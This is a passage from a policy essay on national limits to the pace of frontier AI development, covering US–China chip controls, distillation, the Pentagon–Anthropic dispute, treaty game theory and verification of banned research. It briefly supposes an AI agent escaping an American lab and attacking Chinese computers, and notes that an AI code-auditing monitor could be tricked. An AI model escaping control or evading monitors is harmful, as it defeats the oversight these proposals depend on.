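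In the long run, the controls also encourage China to replace American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Once China can make enough good chips, Washington will no longer gain leverage by withholding American ones. A pace rule that depends on export controls would therefore work better in the next few years than in the 2030s.

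### Guarding the models

A rival can take a developer's work by stealing its model weights, learning its research secrets, or using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Parrack considers the American lead illusory as long as China can do these things, because China could capture much of it overnight.

Better security reduces what a rival gains from a partial slowdown, even though the pause in the example slowed the rival because the rival was copying. Suppose again that half of the rival's progress is its own and half comes from copying. If home developers go at half speed, the rival goes at three quarters of its old speed (one half from its own work and one quarter from copying) and gains 3 months a year. If they also stop the copying, the rival goes at half speed too and gains nothing. During a complete halt, security makes no difference to what the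 rival gains, because there is nothing new to copy. When home developers go at full speed, stopping the copying adds 6 months a year to their lead, which they can use later. A government that plans a slowdown should therefore improve security first, or at least at the same time.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. It suggests that a country that slowed its research and hurried to secure it might have a larger lead when it reached superhuman AI than one that raced. Without that security, China could get such a system soon after the American company that built it, and the lead from racing would be only a few weeks.

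There are signs that copying matters. Ahmed (2026) wrote in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, might put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. But developers can't stop distillation completely while they sell answers to millions of customers. Rivals can also learn from researchers who change jobs and from the American companies that publish their weights. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December. It scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot probably learned little from it, but a stronger open model would help every rival at once.

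### Closing the market

A government could also apply the sales ban described earlier to foreign developers that exceed its pace limit. This is the counterpart of the carbon charge at the border. The ban would remove part of the reward for racing and prevent a Chinese company from winning the customers of American companies that had slowed down.

It is the weakest of the three tools against a Chinese rival. An importer can document how a steelworks made its steel, but nobody outside an AI lab can easily check how fast it trained its models or what it uses internally. ChinaTalk complains in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the US government does not even know how China uses the compute it has. Chinese companies also have a large home market, and their government could pay for a frontier project that sold nothing abroad.

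Open weights create another gap in a national rule, since an American firm can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on its own servers. Washington could forbid this, or forbid cloud companies from offering such models, since it has jurisdiction over all of these companies. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against one. A ban would be expensive for customers. In September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, and Cloutier and colleagues consider the newest open models good enough for many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic has built its revenue.

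The threat should work better against developers in countries that depend on American or European customers, such as Canada or the Gulf states. If those countries cooperated, a national rule would at least have fewer gaps.

### Is a short lead worth the safety given up for it?

People who put protecting America's lead above almost everything else usually think that AI could decide who holds power in the world. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. It also argues that a lead makes AI safer, because a country that is well ahead has room to be cautious at the most dangerous moment, unlike one in a close race. Anthropic makes a related case for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and thinks China would be most willing to cooperate on safety if America kept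 its advantage. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

Abiri replies that countries are giving up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months whatever a country does, it gains little by dropping its rules, and every country that drops them makes the others less safe.

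Later data support only part of this, because the gap did not close. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% on average in the year before June 2026, and Raschka's figures give 8% for December. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend, but they do show that the American lead continued after one of the tests put the gap at 2% in early 2025. Raschka's time lags are more consistent and have shrunk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights were released, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

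Any particular advantage does disappear within a few months, as Abiri says, but by then the leader has usually found another, so a follower that is always three months late never leads. If the first country to automate AI research stays ahead for good, even a short lead at the right moment could matter a great deal. If capabilities keep spreading as they have so far, a three-month lead will give the leader about three months of better software.

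Abiri's case is stronger on what countries gain by giving up safety. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules then under discussion, plus those activists were likely to seek next, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. At 2%, America's tenfold advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times. If the rules instead slowed development by 2%, developers would lose about a week a year. Dropping the rules would recover that week, but if half of American progress passes to China, the lead would grow by only half a week. Some of the politicians and officials who worry about losing that week have supported chip sales that would cut the compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold.

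Rules may even save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of the delay. Navigating AI Risks gives an older example from 1974, when Congress limited what credit card holders had to pay for fraud. The card networks could no longer pass those losses on, so they began using neural networks to detect suspicious purchases, one of the first commercial uses of the technology. Abiri makes similar claims about environmental standards and electric cars. This evidence is about safety floors, and doesn't show that a company would develop AI faster under a law that limited its speed.

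Some lost safety can be recovered. A legislature can restore a rule that it repealed, though hiring and training inspectors again would take years. But it can't undo what happened while the rule was gone. As Barnett argued, nobody can reliably delete a dangerous model once a company has trained it, and a rival that has stolen the weights will not give them back.

A pace rule gives up far more of the lead over a foreign rival than a floor does, so the rival is a serious objection to how long a pace rule lasts. The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown in America alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Amodei asked for roughly a year. If safety research needs five years, China will have to be persuaded to slow down as well.

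## Would racing states restrain their companies, and could they do so together?

The American and Chinese governments could both slow their own developers, but they are racing each other and may not want to. Officials who fear a foreign rival may see AI companies more as part of the country's defences than as a danger.

### How a rival abroad changes policy at home

Suppose a government that adopts a national pace rule for its AI companies gains 5 in safety and loses 2 in growth, for a net gain of 3 (these figures are invented). If its rival doesn't slow its own companies, the government also loses g by falling behind. If only the rival slows down, the government gains g by pulling ahead.

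When g is 1, the government does better by slowing its companies, whatever the rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival holds back. When g is 4, it does better by racing. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the rival races, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back. If g is 4 for both governments, both will race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both slowed their companies.

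The two examples differ only in the cost of falling behind, not in the danger from AI or the government's power over its companies. A company that opposes a pace rule therefore has good reason to talk about China. Raising officials' estimate of g can work as well as persuading them that AI is safe, though the higher estimate may still be correct.

The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), called this kind of entanglement a two-level game. Leaders bargain with other governments at the international level and need enough support from legislators, officials, companies and voters at the domestic level. Putnam called the agreements that would get this support a country's win-set. Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

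A small win-set can help a negotiator, since a president who says the Senate will never accept a two-year pause may get a one-year pause instead. It can also prevent an agreement. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in June 1979, but asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both countries largely kept to its limits for several years, though nobody could have forced them to.

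Putnam's main example was more hopeful. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. He argued that neither government would have acted without the deal, and that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what its own country promised. A similar deal could help American officials who want a pace rule. Their opponents can now reply that China won't slow down. A Chinese commitment that Americans could verify would weaken this reply, and might win over members of Congress who would never vote for a rule that bound only American companies.

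### What Washington has wanted so far

Trump's policy in 2026 looks like that of a government with a high g, and his administration would evidently rather slow China than American companies. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he argued before his September summit with Xi Jinping for unfettered development to keep America's edge. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called American labs' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

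Officials have still asked for safety measures, including voluntary testing before release and the audits in the White House Accord. These measures reduce the country's lead only slightly, so a government can want them even when g is high. A pace rule reduces the lead much more, and the administration has shown no interest in imposing one alone.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department used its power against Anthropic in a dispute over how it could use the company's Claude models, not to slow the company down. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, on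 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude created a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth relied on two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations in August as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business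 with the company.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed decisions that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

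The department has a fair point that an army needs equipment it can rely on, and any customer may choose another supplier. But forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all went well beyond choosing another supplier. The government had weakened the incentive for restraint, because other developers could see that keeping a restriction might cost them billions. However, Anthropic's restrictions concerned how the military could use its models, and a government that rejects those may still accept limits on how companies develop AI. The greater difficulty is that the same government wants to buy the most capable models it can get, and a rule limiting the pace of development would delay them.

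### Beijing and its companies

China's leaders face fewer obstacles at home. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant restructured its business instead of fighting the government in court. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed in 2021, but Beijing relaxed it when economic growth weakened. In February 2025, Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ant's founder, Jack Ma.

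Beijing has used this power to control content, finance and the transfer of technology abroad, as in the Manus case, but not to slow AI. Like Washington, it wants companies to obey the government and also to move quickly on AI. A State Council plan of August 2025 called for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027.

Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to set limits. At the White House in September, he said both countries could and should keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times reported. This carries little risk for him, because the country that is behind usually benefits when both promise to slow down and only the country ahead does. He could also carry out a deal more easily than an American president, because he needs the consent of fewer people. But foreigners would find it harder to tell whether he had kept to it, since China has no independent courts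 or free press to expose cheating.

### Nine companies or two governments

National regulation can greatly reduce the number of parties that have to agree. Suppose there are five American and four Chinese developers. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all nine keep it is about 39%. For two equally reliable governments, it is 81%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an older argument by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large stake in common.

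Putnam distinguished between leaders who break a promise deliberately and those who break it because they can't get it accepted at home. He called the second case involuntary defection. Without a domestic rule on the pace of AI development, a president could promise China a pause that American companies then ignored. An effective rule would let him deliver the pause, so China would have to worry mainly about whether he wanted to.

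States are harder to trust in other ways. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, but its shareholders still live in an independent country. A government that expects the loser to end up under the winner's control has much more reason to cheat. It can also hide a project on a military base and imprison anyone who talks about it. If these differences cut each government's chance of keeping the agreement from 90% to 60%, the chance that both keep it falls to 36%, slightly below the chance for the nine companies.

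However, this comparison overstates how reliable the companies would be. Nothing would make nine companies in two rival countries 90% reliable unless their governments helped enforce the agreement, and those governments could also help them break it. National rules solve the problem among companies in the same country, but not the harder problem between the United States and China.

### How bank regulators agreed

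States can sometimes end races among themselves, although people who compare them with companies often assume they can't. National regulators have slowed several races towards weaker rules without creating a world government.

One of these races concerned bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. More capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so countries that require more of it put their own banks at a disadvantage. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese competitors with less capital would undercut them.

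In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a common capital standard for banks. Foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London could expect to face it too. Eighteen months later the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from the leading economies, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The Committee has no legal power, so countries had to put the rule into their own law, and more than 100 eventually did.

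Access to two financial centres gave governments a strong reason to join, and supervisors who met regularly could compare what they were doing. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American officials also wanted to shift some of the cost of stricter rules onto Japanese banks. Governments could therefore reach an agreement without all gaining equally from it.

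Banks soon found gaps in the Basel capital rules. A promise to lend for less than a year required no capital, so they made many that lasted 364 days. Later rules let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. Britain's regulator gave Northern Rock permission to do this in June 2007, and the bank announced a higher dividend. By mid-September, savers were queuing to take out their money. National governments also changed the rules to suit themselves. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but it could not impose a penalty.

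### How ports made ships safer

Shipowners can register their ships in countries that inspect very little. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum. Each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited its ports, and they shared the results.

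The inspectors check ships against international safety conventions. They can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, even if it is registered in a country that never ratified the conventions. They don't need Liberia's help because the ships come to them. Owners have reason to keep their ships in good condition, because detention delays a ship and inspectors now visit ships with a poor record more often.

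Owners can still send their worst ships to regions with weaker inspections. Many old tankers that carry Russian oil to Asia avoid European ports altogether. Inspectors also miss problems. Some had boarded the tanker *Erika* in the years before it broke in two off Brittany in 1999.

AI differs from both shipping and banking. A ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, but a developer can keep its most dangerous model at home and use it for research. The governments in Basel and Paris did not think their security depended on winning. If Japan had believed that thinly capitalised banks would give it permanent military superiority, it would probably have refused the 8% rule. Both agreements set minimum safety standards and could survive some cheating, but one secret AI project might cause a catastrophe.

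The stakes in nuclear arms control are closer to those in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while each was able to destroy the other. In a study Gan cites, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that such agreements are rare because what a state reveals to prove it is complying can also make it easier to attack. Similarly, an inspector who reads an AI developer's code to check for banned research could also copy it.

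### From a treaty to a national rule

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that no developer may use more than 5% of its compute to make models more capable. Each would first have to write this limit into domestic law, with penalties. An American regulator would then register chips and station auditors at American developers, and a Chinese regulator would do the same in China. Finally, each government would have to convince the other that its regulator was doing its job.

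Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member makes the banned activities crimes under its own law and sets up a national authority, and international inspectors check the sites that members declare. The international checks matter in a race because a government has a reason to overlook cheating by its own companies. National rules make those checks much easier by creating registers, logs and auditors' reports that inspectors can compare with what they see.

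Whether one country's restraint reduces the risk also depends on the rule it chooses. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both race. If only the leader restrains its companies, requiring them to spend 25% of their compute on safety and 5% on capability lowers the chance to 41%. However, a ceiling on monthly risk raises it from 80% to 97%, and a rule that companies may use only older models for research raises it to 87%. Both of these rules concentrate the delay in the most dangerous months, when the follower can catch up, leaving two countries with highly dangerous models instead of one.

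The AI Futures Project liked the age limit and the risk limit partly because more of the delay they cause comes late. This timing is a serious drawback on Gan's figures if China is not bound. These rules may therefore make more sense as part of an agreement than as something the United States does alone.

### Finding research that a government wants to hide

Better algorithms could make limits on compute useless, as Barnett warned, and research ideas are much easier to hide than large data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on some of this research.

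Scher cites work by Barnett on the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing power to develop than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models need more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

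The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Monitoring researchers will help less if AI systems take over the research, because they are easier to copy and hide than people. But inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could lawfully or decently monitor people.

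Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight would help find or prevent secret projects, for example by encouraging whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Another 12 would apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as existing developers. For example, an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, which would reduce the risk of inspectors stealing secrets. Someone would still have to make sure that the company had shown the system the right code and had not tricked it. The other eight measures would check how declared chips are used or keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

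Making frontier AI research a crime should discourage most companies and investors. Scher guesses that total effort on this research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. A drop that large seems plausible for a company that obeys the law, but much less so for a secret state project. Scientists on such a project would have little fear of prosecution at home, and might be celebrated if it succeeded.

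Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

### Why an agreement may have a time limit

If one country secretly resumes development during a pause, the other needs enough time to find out and respond. Gan's November 2026 paper shows how this time can shrink even if everyone complies.

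In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. If both countries stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and moves faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

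Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheat who is caught in time gets 1, because the other country resumes the race. Let m be the average number of findings that monitoring would produce per month, and w the time available to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw) . Cheating stops being attractive when

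m ≥ 0.383/w.

At the start, w is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. That gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff for complying. By month 24, w is 5.7 months and m must be more than twice as high.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Complying otherwise yields 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. An m of 0.056 deters cheating only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then outweighs the gain from complying.

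| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **Responding takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | Never |

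The follower in the last row is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in this case. Cheaper monitoring is therefore especially valuable between countries that are nearly equal.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because they depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but after the three-year pause ends, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

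The leader's threat to resume racing if the follower cheats also has to be believable. With the 80% chance of catastrophe from the two-country race, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume, so the follower could cheat without fear. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough that the leader would resume, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. More chips make a secret project faster, so a pause that seems stable can become more fragile every month. Longer pauses, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035 to 2040, need some way to offset this. Countries could plan to strengthen monitoring later in the pause. They could also limit how many chips they add. If compute stopped growing, a secret project would no longer gain speed by starting later. Only a few companies can make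 the most advanced chips, so governments would have relatively few factories to watch.

How much an agreement adds depends heavily on what happens after one country reaches the most advanced AI. In Gan's baseline, the first country to do so ends the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's programme. A 12-month pause by the leader alone then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27%. An agreement helps mainly by extending the pause to 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7%. But if the follower later completes its own dangerous development, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%. Two countries that want lasting safety would therefore need to agree on what happens after the pause, including how carefully the follower resumes.

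### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw these talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Using the talks this way may help Washington judge how large its lead is, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

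China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

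In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue does not commit either side to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

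Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though the phrase could cover almost anything.

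These talks could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Shared testing methods could also help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which they would need to do before limiting such models. But neither government has accepted a limit on development or offered to let the other inspect its companies.

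Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Moving from an emergency channel to a binding limit may take a long time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first agreement to limit strategic missiles until 1972.
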